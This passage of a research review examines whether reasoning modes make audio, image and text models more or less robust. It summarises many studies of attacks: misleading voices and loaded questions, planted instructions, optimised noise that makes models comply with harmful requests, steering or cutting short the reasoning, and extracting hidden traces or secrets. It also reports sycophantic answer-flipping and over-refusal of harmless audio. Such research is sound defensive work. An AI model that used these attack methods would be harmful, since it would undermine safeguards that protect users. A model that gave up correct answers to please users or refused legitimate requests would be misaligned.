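| Fine-tuning damaged the detector | Makes it answer without a trace | It still does worse than a detector trained to answer directly on the same clips |

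For text models, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two of these explanations. In work it cites by Wu and colleagues (2026), performance rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, because errors accumulate at a rate that depends on how hard each step is. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to limited attention. If so, long reasoning should fail even when every step is easy.

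### Audio perception decay

The most detailed evidence on audio comes from *When Scaling Fails*, which introduced the term "audio perception decay" for a model's tendency to omit or invent more sounds as its reasoning gets longer. Twelve models answered questions from MMAR, a set of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds. Google's Gemini-3-Pro then compared the sounds mentioned in each reasoning trace with its own description of the recording. People who checked 100 examples agreed with its judgments 92% of the time, and using GPT-5 as the judge instead changed the scores by at most about two points.

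In four open models, the accuracy of both the perceived sounds and the final answers fell as reasoning traces got longer, eventually to zero. Two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-Audio, showed no such decline.

Hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so this pattern alone proves little. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a study in which wrong responses used 225% more tokens, but the models were text-only, so lost audio evidence can't explain the result. To account for difficulty, *When Scaling Fails* grouped questions by how hard they were and compared short, medium and long traces within each group. For all six models in this test, perception accuracy fell as traces got longer on both easy and medium questions. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 31.7% on easy questions and from 37.3% to 22.0% on medium ones. Even for Step-Audio-R1, whose developers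 had tried to base its reasoning on sound, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 51.1% on easy questions.

The way the study measured perception exaggerates the decline. Its formula is

$$\text{perception accuracy} = \frac{\text{matched}}{\text{matched} + \text{hallucinated} + \text{misused} + \text{neutral}}$$

A sound counts as matched only if the question requires it. If the question is about a barking dog, a trace that mentions only the bark scores 100%, but one that also correctly mentions wind and traffic scores 33%. Such harmless mentions made up about 6% to 14% of the total, depending on the model, so they probably don't explain the whole decline. The study doesn't report whether they became more common in longer traces.

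The order of the output matters even more, because an explanation written after an answer can't have made that answer wrong. The researchers prompted the commercial models, and the open models without reasoning training, to answer first and give their reasoning afterwards. They reran the open models with the reasoning first and still found the decline, but they don't report doing the same for the commercial models. So it's unclear whether Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-Audio can reason at length without losing track of the sound, or whether the test didn't require them to.

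A training experiment gives better evidence that reasoning can hurt performance on clean audio. The researchers used reinforcement learning with the same settings to train Qwen2.5-Omni either to answer directly or to reason first, and compared both versions with their own method, MPAR².

| Version of Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | MMAR | Average length on MMAR (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% | 55.2% | 9 |
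| Trained to answer directly | 70.6% | 57.2% | 6 |
| Trained to reason, with rewards for format and answer | 68.3% | 54.6% | 549 |
| Trained with MPAR² | 74.6% | 60.3% | 497 |

The model scored 2.3 points lower on MMAU and 2.6 points lower on MMAR after ordinary reasoning training than after direct training. With 1,000 questions, a gap of 2.6 points could be chance, though the score fell on both tests. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing a trace from that of learning to write one, because the researchers didn't report how the reasoning model performed when it had to answer at once.

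MPAR² teaches a model to describe the relevant sounds in order, split the question into smaller ones, answer them from the description, and then check its work. During reinforcement learning, another language model scores each stage against a written description of the recording. The trained model's attention to the sound peaked early in its reasoning, then rose and fell repeatedly, but always stayed above the untrained model's level. Its accuracy no longer declined as the reasoning got longer.

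MPAR² produced reasoning traces almost as long as those from ordinary reasoning training, so length alone can't explain the harm. But the gain could have several sources. MPAR² also began with fine-tuning on 4,600 written examples, and a version with the same format but only a simple reward for correct answers and formatting already reached 72.8% on MMAU. The full method doubled perception accuracy from 31.7% to 63.5%, but its training had rewarded agreement with AI-written descriptions, and the test measured much the same thing. Accuracy on MMAR rose by only 5 points. The study didn't test MPAR² under attack.

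### Hearing that a recording is damaged

Results on general questions about sound may be a poor guide to deepfake detection, where the evidence is often a slight distortion. In *MRMAD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models hear distortion. They damaged clean clips in nine ways, including noise, echo, lost packets and the artefacts of neural vocoders, the programs that generate the waveform in many speech synthesisers. In 8,400 questions, models had to identify the type of damage, say which of two clips was worse, or rank three clips.

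Four models came in matched versions with and without reasoning. On average, reasoning changed accuracy by −0.25 points for identifying damage, +0.93 for comparing two clips and −0.79 for ranking three. Qwen3-Omni gained 1.27, 8.06 and 6.50 points on these tasks, so the other three models must have lost about 0.8, 1.4 and 3.2 points on average.

These small average effects don't rule out that reasoning harms audio perception. Most of the open models scored close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Qwen3-Omni gained most on tasks that required comparing several clips, which fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps most on tasks with several steps. Its two versions also differ in training, so its gains may not come from reasoning alone.

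Many of the errors seem to start before a model writes anything. Li and colleagues compared the vectors that reach the language model for a clean clip and for its damaged copy. In SALMONN, an open audio model, the two sets were nearly identical even when the damage was severe, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni's differed more. Neither mode can recover evidence lost at this stage. But similar vectors may still differ in a small, consistent way that a simple classifier could detect, and Jo and colleagues trained probes that recovered a great deal that the model's own answers missed.

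Another experiment suggests that models don't use all the sound they receive. The questions about the type of damage came with a clean copy of the clip for comparison. Replacing that copy with random noise made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-Omni or Audio Flamingo 3. Neither was running in a reasoning mode, so long reasoning traces can't be the only reason models fail to use sound.

### Evidence from image models

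Researchers have studied the link between reasoning and perception more closely in image models. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight hallucinated more on five tests of visual perception, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the instructions, and longer reasoning reduced attention to the image further.

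Liu, Xu and colleagues then changed the length of the reasoning directly, which none of the audio experiments did. They averaged a model's internal vectors over long traces and over short ones, took the difference *d*, and added a multiple of it at every layer:

$$S' = S + \alpha d$$

A positive α lengthened the reasoning and a negative one shortened it. Performance generally rose and then fell as reasoning got longer, and it usually peaked at a shorter length for perception than for mathematics. Adding a vector at every layer could disturb a model in other ways, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers used simpler ways to control length, such as a token limit.

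The same study gives some support to the idea that training causes part of the damage. On four perception tests, the original model did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models first fine-tuned on written reasoning did worst. The deepfake detectors learned by imitating written reasoning, the step associated with the worst scores here. When Liu, Xu and colleagues left the reasoning section empty, the reasoning models did even worse than with reasoning of normal length. Removing the written words should have helped if they were the whole problem. But the models hadn't learned to answer with an empty reasoning section, so the unfamiliar format could also explain the drop.

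*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how mistakes in the reasoning trace relate to mistakes in the answer. When the reasoning described something that wasn't in the image, most of the answers also contained hallucinations, more than the original model produced. When the reasoning was free of hallucinations, the answers almost always were too. This is consistent with compounding errors, but a confusing image could also cause both mistakes independently.

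Fang and colleagues also removed the least informative 10% of tokens from the models' own traces and fine-tuned the models on the shortened versions. Hallucinations fell noticeably, although the training added no new information about the images. With less filler in their traces, the models may attend more to the image. A comparison with models fine-tuned on the full traces would show how much of the improvement came from shortening them.

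Image models may not be a perfect guide to audio, because sound unfolds over time and a model often receives far fewer vectors for a short clip than for a picture. With fewer vectors, the sound's share of the model's attention could shrink sooner.

### Worse hearing and easier attacks

Most of these experiments used clean inputs, so they support the claim that reasoning can harm perception even without an attack, at least in some models. Testing whether reasoning also makes attacks more damaging requires comparing how much accuracy attacks remove with reasoning and without it. If the success rates that Nguyen and colleagues report cover all clips, acoustic attacks lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by about the same amount on average in both modes. The exception is Audio Flamingo 3, which lost about 44 points with reasoning and 20 without, even though its clean accuracy in that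 test was higher with reasoning (97.4% against 94.5%).

Reasoning can make a detector less accurate on clean audio but more resistant to attack. A detector that answers directly may rely on a faint buzz that it can't describe, so it does very well on clean clips but fails when the sound of rain covers the buzz. A reasoning detector that relies on pauses and breathing might miss more fakes in clean audio but lose less accuracy in the rain. If errors compound during reasoning, however, the detector would be easier to attack, since an attacker would need to change only its first statement. Damage from fine-tuning could either raise or lower resistance, though a detector with weaker evidence for each correct verdict should be easier to push into a wrong one.

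A tester with access to a detector can swap its reasoning traces to find out whether an attack works through the written reasoning or directly through the sound. The detector first writes one trace for a clean clip and another for the attacked version. The tester then pairs each recording with the other's trace and asks for a verdict. If the detector makes the error on the clean recording with the attacked clip's trace, the attack worked through the words. If it makes the error on the attacked recording with the clean clip's trace, the sound influenced the verdict directly, and turning reasoning off is unlikely to remove the weakness.

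## Misleading speech and harmful spoken requests

A spoken lie or dangerous request succeeds as an attack if the model treats the lie as true or complies with the request, even if it transcribes every word correctly.

### Sounds that are not there

Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, tested how readily models accept that a recording contains a sound when it does not. For each clip of everyday sounds or music, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed four absent sounds, two that would suit the scene and two that would not. The researchers then asked about each sound with a direct question, such as whether seagulls are audible, and with a loaded question that assumes the sound is present, such as how far away the seagulls are.

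In a second version of the test, a synthetic voice at the start of the clip mentions the absent sound, for instance by insisting that it heard a dog. The model then has to describe everything it hears or answer a loaded question. An attack succeeds if the model responds as if the absent sound were real. GPT-5.2 judged whether each attack succeeded, and its judgments matched people's on 92.4% of 200 examples.

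Loaded questions misled even strong models. In tests with typed questions about absent sounds that didn't suit the scene, Gemini 3 Pro accepted 10.9% of the sounds as present when asked directly and 59.7% when the question was loaded. For Audio Flamingo 3, the figures were 1.9% and 87.1%.

Seth and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-Omni with and without "Let's think step by step" at the end of the question, so both modes of the audio model use the same weights. The table gives the attack success rate.

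| Attack | Absent sound | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed direct question | Unlikely | 23.6% | 13.6% | −10.0 |
| Typed direct question | Plausible | 28.3% | 21.6% | −6.7 |
| Typed loaded question | Unlikely | 68.7% | 82.9% | +14.2 |
| Typed loaded question | Plausible | 79.2% | 86.9% | +7.7 |
| Misleading voice, then "describe what you hear" | Unlikely | 68.9% | 79.4% | +10.5 |
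| Misleading voice, then "describe what you hear" | Plausible | 94.6% | 94.2% | −0.4 |
| Misleading voice, then loaded question | Unlikely | 59.6% | 72.2% | +12.6 |
| Misleading voice, then loaded question | Plausible | 96.7% | 97.3% | +0.6 |

The prompt helped only when the question was whether the sound was there. A loaded question is about something else, such as a distance or a cause, and the model may use its written steps to work that out without checking the premise. In the two cases where the prompt made almost no difference, the attack already worked about 95% of the time, so its success rate could not rise much.

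If the 6,500 test questions are spread evenly over these eight rows, each row has about 800, and the six larger changes are too big to be due to chance. But they come from one model and one prompt, and the study doesn't report how often the model wrote out its steps. All the questions in the table are also about absent sounds. If the prompt made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "no" more often, the model would do better on the direct questions here and worse on questions about sounds that are present. More "no" answers couldn't explain why it did worse on the loaded questions.

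Qwen2.5-Omni also gave less attention to the sound when answering loaded questions than direct ones. This fits the idea that a model can rely on text at the expense of the recording, but Seth and colleagues didn't measure whether reasoning reduced attention to the sound further.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni on pairs of good and bad answers worked better than prompting. It cut the success rate of typed loaded questions about unlikely sounds from 68.7% to 39.0%, but a misleading voice followed by a loaded question about a plausible sound still succeeded 86.6% of the time.

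### Planted instructions and false answers

Across five models, Hou and colleagues found that reasoning ability had a slight positive correlation with robustness for two kinds of attack and a negative one for the others. Because this compares different models, it can't show what switching reasoning on would do to any one of them. The reasoning scores come from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult text problems. Models that do well on these problems may also be better at following instructions, and Hou and colleagues found that robustness fell as this ability rose, most steeply for spoken instructions. Such a model might follow a planted instruction because it follows instructions in general, whether or not it writes out its reasoning.

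The individual results also give little support for a trend line, because adding or removing one model could change the slope considerably. Phi-4 resisted 94% of the planted instructions and Qwen-omni-turbo 92%, while SALMONN resisted 48%, Qwen2-Audio 10% and GPT-4o-audio 3%.

Some models may seem robust only because they perceive audio poorly. SALMONN scored 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 for robustness when a planted voice gave it a false reference point for judging emotion or sound quality. The score depends on how much the voice changes the model's ratings of recordings that deserve a low rating, so a model that gave every recording the same rating would score 1.

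In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) report a similar case. Misleading speech hardly affected PandaGPT, an older model, which they attribute to the model's limited speech recognition.

More capable models were easier to mislead. Chen and Ghadiyaram edited videos so that a voice stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and measured the share of all questions on which models chose that answer. The share rose from 14.4% to 61.4% for Qwen3-Omni, from 9.5% to 43.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 10.0% to 32.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random speech had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-Omni, so the effect came from the content of the speech. The main results do not compare the same model with thinking on and off.

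### Users who push back

A false claim can also come from the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) introduced SYAUDIO, a sycophancy test with 4,319 multiple-choice questions on sounds, speech, arithmetic and ethics. They asked five models each question, then challenged the answer or suggested another. In a single-turn variant, they put a wrong answer in the instruction, for example by asking the model to analyse "the provided audio about" something it isn't about. The main measure is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes.

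Every prompt in SYAUDIO asks the model to reason step by step from the audio, so SYAUDIO doesn't compare responses with and without explicit reasoning. Its results do show that asking for reasoning is a weak defence. On MMAR, the harder of its two listening tests, including a wrong answer in the instruction changed 39.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers, 54.5% of Qwen2.5-Omni's and 72.6% of Audio Flamingo 3's. Between 88% and 98% of the changed answers matched the one in the instruction. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 7% and 15% of correct answers.

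The results were different for spoken arithmetic, where the same trick changed only 2.2% of Gemini's correct answers and 3.5% of Qwen2.5-Omni's, but 36.1% of Audio Flamingo 3's. One explanation is that written steps protect an answer that a model can derive in words. Audio Flamingo 3 happens to fit this explanation because, in a run on the 1,319 arithmetic problems, it returned only a letter each time despite being prompted to reason.

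Differences in ability explain the result equally well. Before any pressure, Gemini solved 95.8% of the problems and Qwen2.5-Omni 89.2%, while Audio Flamingo 3 solved 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model may give up a correct answer more easily if it only guessed it. Running Audio Flamingo 3 again, this time with written-out reasoning, would help separate the two explanations.

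Two examples from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio show how a reasoning trace can change under pressure. In the first, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed, and the rower covers 80 feet. The model correctly answers 16 litres. When the user suggests 8, the model repeats its working as far as eight lots of two litres, then gives the total as 8.

In the second example, the model is asked why a man on a recording says "wait". At first it answers that he is probably opening the door, because people are hurrying to leave. After an instruction that mentions finding keys, it uses the same hurry as evidence that he needs his keys. The false sum in the first example is easy to spot, but this argument seems sensible enough that a reader would have to hear the recording to doubt it.

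Misleading remarks had more effect when the input included speech. Across three model families, they changed an average of 14.1% of correct answers when both the question and the remark were typed, about 18.5% when one was spoken, and 41.5% when both were spoken, as in a conversation with a voice assistant. The size of the last increase is uncertain because the fully spoken results for Qwen2-Audio are consistent with samples of only about 100 questions from each test.

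Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples of rejecting false feedback and accepting valid corrections. Even after this training, Qwen2-Audio abandoned 56.7% of its correct answers on MMAR when the instruction included a wrong answer, down from 69.9%.

### Harmful requests after reasoning training

A model misled by a false claim gives a wrong answer, but one that complies with a harmful request may answer correctly, so the test for harmful requests is whether the model refuses. In *Rebellion*, Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning training affects refusal in Qwen2-Audio.

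They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 arithmetic problems and 1,000 general instructions, all with written reasoning. For most versions, they added 1,000 harmful questions with reasoning and a safe answer, and varied the weight of these safety examples in training.

The researchers then tested three kinds of request, all in synthetic speech. Plain requests ask for something harmful outright, and rephrased ones word it less openly. The third kind adds a few seconds of noise, which the researchers tuned to each model, using full access to its internals, to make the model skip its reasoning and begin by agreeing. The harmful score is the share of all responses that a moderation model labels unsafe.

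| Version of Qwen2-Audio | Plain requests | Rephrased requests | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.3% | 68.6% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning training, no safety examples | 34.8% | 84.5% | 65.0% |
| Reasoning training, half the weight on safety | 0% | 50.6% | 26.3% |
| Noise-robust reasoning training | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |

Reasoning training without safety examples made Qwen2-Audio more likely to comply with plain and rephrased harmful requests, but less likely to comply under optimised noise. Huang and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on the same questions and final answers without the reasoning traces, so their results don't show that reasoning weakens refusals.

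Training ran through the examples 16 times, and the ordinary ones contain nothing to refuse. That alone could have made the model refuse less often, whether or not it learned to write out steps. It is also unclear whether the reasoning in the safety examples mattered, since a thousand refusals without it might also have brought the score for plain requests to zero.

The improvement under noise may partly reflect a weak attack. The noise was designed to produce a response with an empty reasoning section, which is unnatural for a model that has learned to reason first, so a different target might have worked better. The noise also lasted only about three seconds. For the version with half the weight on safety, doubling the length raised the harmful score from 26.3% to 85.0%. Huang and colleagues don't report results with longer noise for the version without safety examples.

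Increasing the weight on safety did not steadily improve the results. With only safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 0.6% of rephrased requests but to 87.5% of those with optimised noise, and its arithmetic accuracy was about half that of the evenly weighted version (18.1% against 36.3%). Some of the variation under noise may be due to chance in how the noise was optimised. Every score in the noise column is a multiple of 1.25, as it would be with 80 requests, in which case a single response would change the score by 1.25 percentage points.

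### Training against the worst disturbance

Huang and colleagues suspected that noise works by shifting the model's internal vectors. Before the noise, the trained models never predicted "Sure" as the next word after a harmful request. After a small shift in the vectors, they predicted it for at least 74% of requests. The researchers therefore trained the model to refuse even while they disturbed those vectors on purpose. The objective is

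$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\alpha f_{\epsilon}(w; D_{\text{safety}}) + (1-\alpha) f(w; D_{\text{benign}})$$

Here *w* is the model's weights, *f* is the training loss on each set of examples, and α is the weight on safety. The disturbance ε has size at most ρ, and $f_{\epsilon}$ is the loss under that disturbance. The inner maximization searches for the disturbance that most hinders the model from producing the safe reasoning and answer, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model produces them anyway.

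Finding the exact worst disturbance at every step would take too long, so the method approximates it from the gradient, the direction in which the safety loss rises fastest:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla f(w; D_{\text{safety}})}{\|\nabla f(w; D_{\text{safety}})\|}$$

Each training step computes this disturbance, recalculates the safety loss with it applied, and updates the weights using both that loss and the ordinary one. Each step needs three gradient calculations instead of the standard two. Arithmetic accuracy stayed at 36.3%.

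The researchers then tuned longer noise against both versions, each with half the weight on safety:

| Length of noise | Standard reasoning training | Noise-robust training |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | 26.3% | 1.3% |
| About 6 seconds | 85.0% | 8.8% |
| About 9 seconds | 90.0% | 28.8% |
| About 12 seconds | 90.0% | 32.5% |

Robust training still helped a great deal against the longest noise, but about a third of the responses were unsafe even with it. The 1.3% in the main comparison therefore applies only to a short attack.

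With the longest noise, 65% of the robust model's responses began with "Sure", twice the share that were unsafe, so at least half of the responses that began this way must have ended safely. In a published example, the model agrees to help, then starts reasoning, recognises the harm and refuses. This is the best sign in *Rebellion* that the reasoning itself can protect a model, since the noise had already made it skip its usual first steps. But a model trained to refuse without reasoning might also recover after agreeing to help, and nobody trained one for comparison. The noise also targeted only the opening of the response, and an attack on the later reasoning might work better.

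When the size of the disturbance, ρ, was ten times larger, the harmful score under three-second noise rose from 1.3% to 28.8%, and some plain requests began to succeed again. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large disturbance makes the safety examples too hard to learn.

Robust training also eliminated unsafe responses to rephrased requests, which contain no added noise. The model may have become better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on arithmetic and biology, but not refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

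Such refusals are already common in audio models. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) comb(ines) speech that sounds harmful by itself with background sounds that make it innocent, in settings such as games, cooking and emergencies. Twelve models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these recordings. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate, so robust training could easily raise it.

### Turning thinking on and off

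*Rebellion* compares a model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether the owner of a finished model should turn thinking on. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) comes closer to that question by testing Qwen3-Omni and MiMo-Audio alongside their thinking variants on spoken safety tasks. It notes that the reasoning modes "can behave differently". The MiMo-Audio comparison is more useful because the two Qwen3-Omni models were trained differently.

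In some of its tasks, the safe response depends on noticing who is speaking or listening, such as a child. The model has to detect the voice and then act on it, and reasoning might help with the second step even if it doesn't help with the first. Small differences between modes would be hard to interpret, though, because scores varied with a standard deviation of up to 5.4 points when the researchers repeated three of these tasks at several temperatures.

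No published study appears to have turned thinking on and off in one audio model and tuned a separate attack to each mode. Studies of text models have tested the effect of turning thinking on more directly, but their results are mixed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that it raised Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers at all four model sizes. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) found that thinking made its own model easier to attack but didn't have the same effect on every model.

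## Attacks on the reasoning process: evidence from image and text models

A model that reasons before it answers writes hundreds or thousands of words that an attacker can interfere with, in addition to the answer itself. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly in image and text models, and their results seem to conflict. Some made one model reason for longer, some switched its reasoning off, and others compared models with different training, so they were often testing different things.

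### What reasoning gives an attacker to aim at

An attacker can cut the reasoning short so that the model answers before checking anything. The optimised noise in *Rebellion* was designed to do this to Qwen2-Audio. In principle, an attacker can also use a distraction to lengthen the reasoning until the model runs out of tokens or keeps repeating the same steps.

Steering the reasoning means supplying a premise or argument that the model then continues. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* tests image models by starting their reasoning with a misleading line of thought. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) put fake reasoning into the user's message, with and without the tags that enclose a model's own thoughts, to try to make three text models reveal records from a protected database. All three refused the vast majority of 6,000 attempts, and the effect of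 the tags varied by model, so a model won't necessarily follow text just because it looks like its own reasoning.

Ordinary evidence can also steer a model's reasoning, even when the model identifies a flaw in it. When Pradhan and Goley asked six text models to review a claim on its own, they identified an impossibly narrow confidence interval at least 95% of the time. When a similar claim competed with three other sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its traces and still endorsed the source in about half of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it in 24% of its traces and still endorsed the source in 77% of those. The models gave impossible statistics too much weight whether reasoning was on or off.

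An attacker who can read the reasoning trace may find valuable information, such as a password that the model keeps out of its answer. The trace could also show why an attack failed. A scammer who reads "no audible breath between sentences" in a detector's trace would know to add breaths.

### Stopping the reasoning

In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) showed how much the apparent benefit of reasoning depends on the attack. Their experiment, now mainly of historical interest, tested open image models on multiple-choice questions about pictures. They had full access to each model and used it to tune faint changes to the pictures that would lead the model to a wrong answer. When the models reasoned before answering, the researchers tried attacks on the answer alone, attacks on both the answer and the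 reasoning, and attacks that tried to make the model skip the reasoning and give a wrong answer immediately. The table shows accuracy on one of the two sets of questions.

| Model | Direct, no attack | Direct, attacked | Reasoning, answer targeted | Reasoning, both targeted | Reasoning, attack stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 (7B) | 61.4% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 29.1% | 2.9% |
| OpenFlamingo | 34.8% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
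| LLaVA | 92.2% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% |

The researchers used only questions that each model answered correctly with reasoning, so accuracy started at 100% in reasoning mode and lower in direct mode. LLaVA gives the fairest comparison because its direct mode also started high. Attacks on the answer cut its accuracy to 0.7% in direct mode and 36.2% in reasoning mode. When the attack made the model skip its reasoning, accuracy in reasoning mode fell to 12.0%. This removed most of the protection that reasoning had provided, but every model still did at least slightly better in reasoning mode than in direct mode. One reason is that the attack didn't always stop the reasoning. MiniGPT4 still reasoned in about 5% of cases.

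Attacking the reasoning as well as the answer worked poorly on MiniGPT4, probably because the attack rewarded any change in the reasoning's wording. Wang and colleagues examined 100 traces from each model and found that successful attacks had usually changed words the answer depended on, while trivial changes tended to leave the answer correct.

Part of the protection may also have come from how the researchers built the attacks. To save time, they refreshed the model's predicted output only once every ten tuning steps, so they often tuned the picture against an outdated trace. This is less of a problem for a one-letter direct answer.

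### More time to reason

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much reasoning the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did. In a typical task, the model received an arithmetic problem, a marked block of text and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the right answer or multiply it by 7.

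More reasoning lowered attack success in most of these tests, often to nearly zero. The same happened when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read. In the multiplication attack, success first rose and then fell as reasoning increased. With very little reasoning, success was apparently low because the model couldn't do the attacker's multiplication, not because it resisted the attack.

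Harmful requests were the main exception. An attacking model had up to 25 tries to rewrite each request, learning from its failures, and it succeeded within a few tries however long the target model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. Once an attacker removes the malicious intent from a question about online privacy, a helpful answer may break no rule, even if the scoring program counts it as a successful attack.

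Forty human attackers, who did not know how long o1-preview was reasoning, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three middle levels were between 15.6 and 16.8, with no steady rise. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. Prompts that had worked at one level also transferred less well to longer reasoning, with 36% working at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

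The study also found two weaknesses specific to reasoning. A prompt that made the model think less raised attack success considerably for o1-mini and less for o1-preview. A monitor could detect this attack because the reasoning becomes unusually short. The opposite problem is thinking too much, which the researchers call "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest reasoning setting, the longest 5% of responses had a higher attack success rate than responses of median length. Difficult inputs could again explain both the length and the failures.

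All these tests compare more reasoning with less, so they don't show how the models would have done without any. OpenAI also gave little detail about how it controlled the amount of reasoning, a criticism Wu, Xiang and colleagues made in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). They tested 12 open text models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They made a model answer when it reached the limit, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

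Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens again made QwQ-32B more robust to two kinds of attack. It ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and kept a secret in its prompt in about 80% of attempts, up from about 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Wu and colleagues point out that their prompts explicitly told the models not to follow other instructions, and that more reasoning gave the models more chance to apply that rule.

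### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning for forbidden content instead of the final answer. The robustness of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Longer reasoning also exposed more secrets and more harmful content.

Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for a leak. If each token has a probability of at least *p* of being forbidden, given that no earlier token was, then, as with repeated tries, a trace of *L* tokens contains a forbidden one with probability at least $1 - (1-p)^L$.

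If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is 1% in a trace of 100 tokens, 9.5% in one of 1,000, and 80% in one of 16,000.

The risk can't fall as a trace grows, because extra words can't remove a secret that the model has already written. How fast it rises depends on whether *p* stays constant. If a model risked quoting the secret only in its first 1,000 tokens, while restating the request, the chance would stay at 9.5% however long it continued. The experiments suggest that the risk did keep growing for these models.

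A leak in the reasoning matters only if it gives the attacker something useful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the final output, so a trace that only repeats the instruction may do no harm. But a leaked password or a dangerous explanation is harmful even if it appears only in the reasoning. Long reasoning can therefore make the final answer safer while making the visible output as a whole less safe.

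Hiding the reasoning trace reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A model that can use tools while it reasons may act on a planted instruction before it answers. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in every case with 100 tokens of reasoning and in about 87% of cases with 8,000 tokens. The tools weren't real, so this evidence is preliminary. Participants in a public competition also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

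### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Other studies compared reasoning models with the base models they were trained from. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image models that reason and their four base models. Another AI model rated each response for harm from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. The paper reports success rates of 59.5% for the reasoning models and 28.2% for the base models, a gap of 31.3 points (the abstract gives 37.44%).

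The headline "attack success rates" seem to come from plain typed requests, despite their name. The average harm ratings reported with them are 3.07 and 1.43. The next table shows the published ratings averaged over ten topics in one of the study's two test sets, for plain requests and for requests with the harmful content moved into an image.

| Reasoning model | Plain request, base → reasoning | Image attack, base → reasoning |
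|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka (Qwen version) | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |
| **Average** | **1.6 → 3.1** | **3.5 → 3.9** |

The reported averages are much closer to the averages for plain requests than to those under attack. The large gap therefore mostly reflects that the reasoning models had become less likely to refuse an undisguised request. Under attack, the base models were already failing, and the reasoning models did only a little worse. Mulberry-Llama, which Fang and colleagues present as an exception whose safety improved, became safer only on plain requests. Under the image attack, its harm rating rose more than any other model's.

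*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven reasoning models with their base models on three tests of resistance to attack. Attack success rose by 11.5 points on average. Three of the models were built on Llama 3.2 Vision, and their average increases were 9, 15 and 30 points. All three write out their reasoning, so the differences must come from how their developers trained them or from the kind of reasoning they learned.

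On a test where the danger is apparent only from the picture and the words together, Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 35.9% for safety, compared with 25.0% for its base model. The extra reasoning may have helped it notice the risk. But R1-Onevision scored 17.3%, compared with 29.9% for its base model.

Both studies compare separately trained models, so they measure the effect of a developer's whole training programme. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) separates the effect of that training from the effect of the written reasoning steps for one model, R1-Onevision. Attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time when the model reasoned normally, 62.0% when its reasoning was suppressed and 57.8% when it was shortened. Most of the weakness remained without the written steps, so those steps can't be its main cause.

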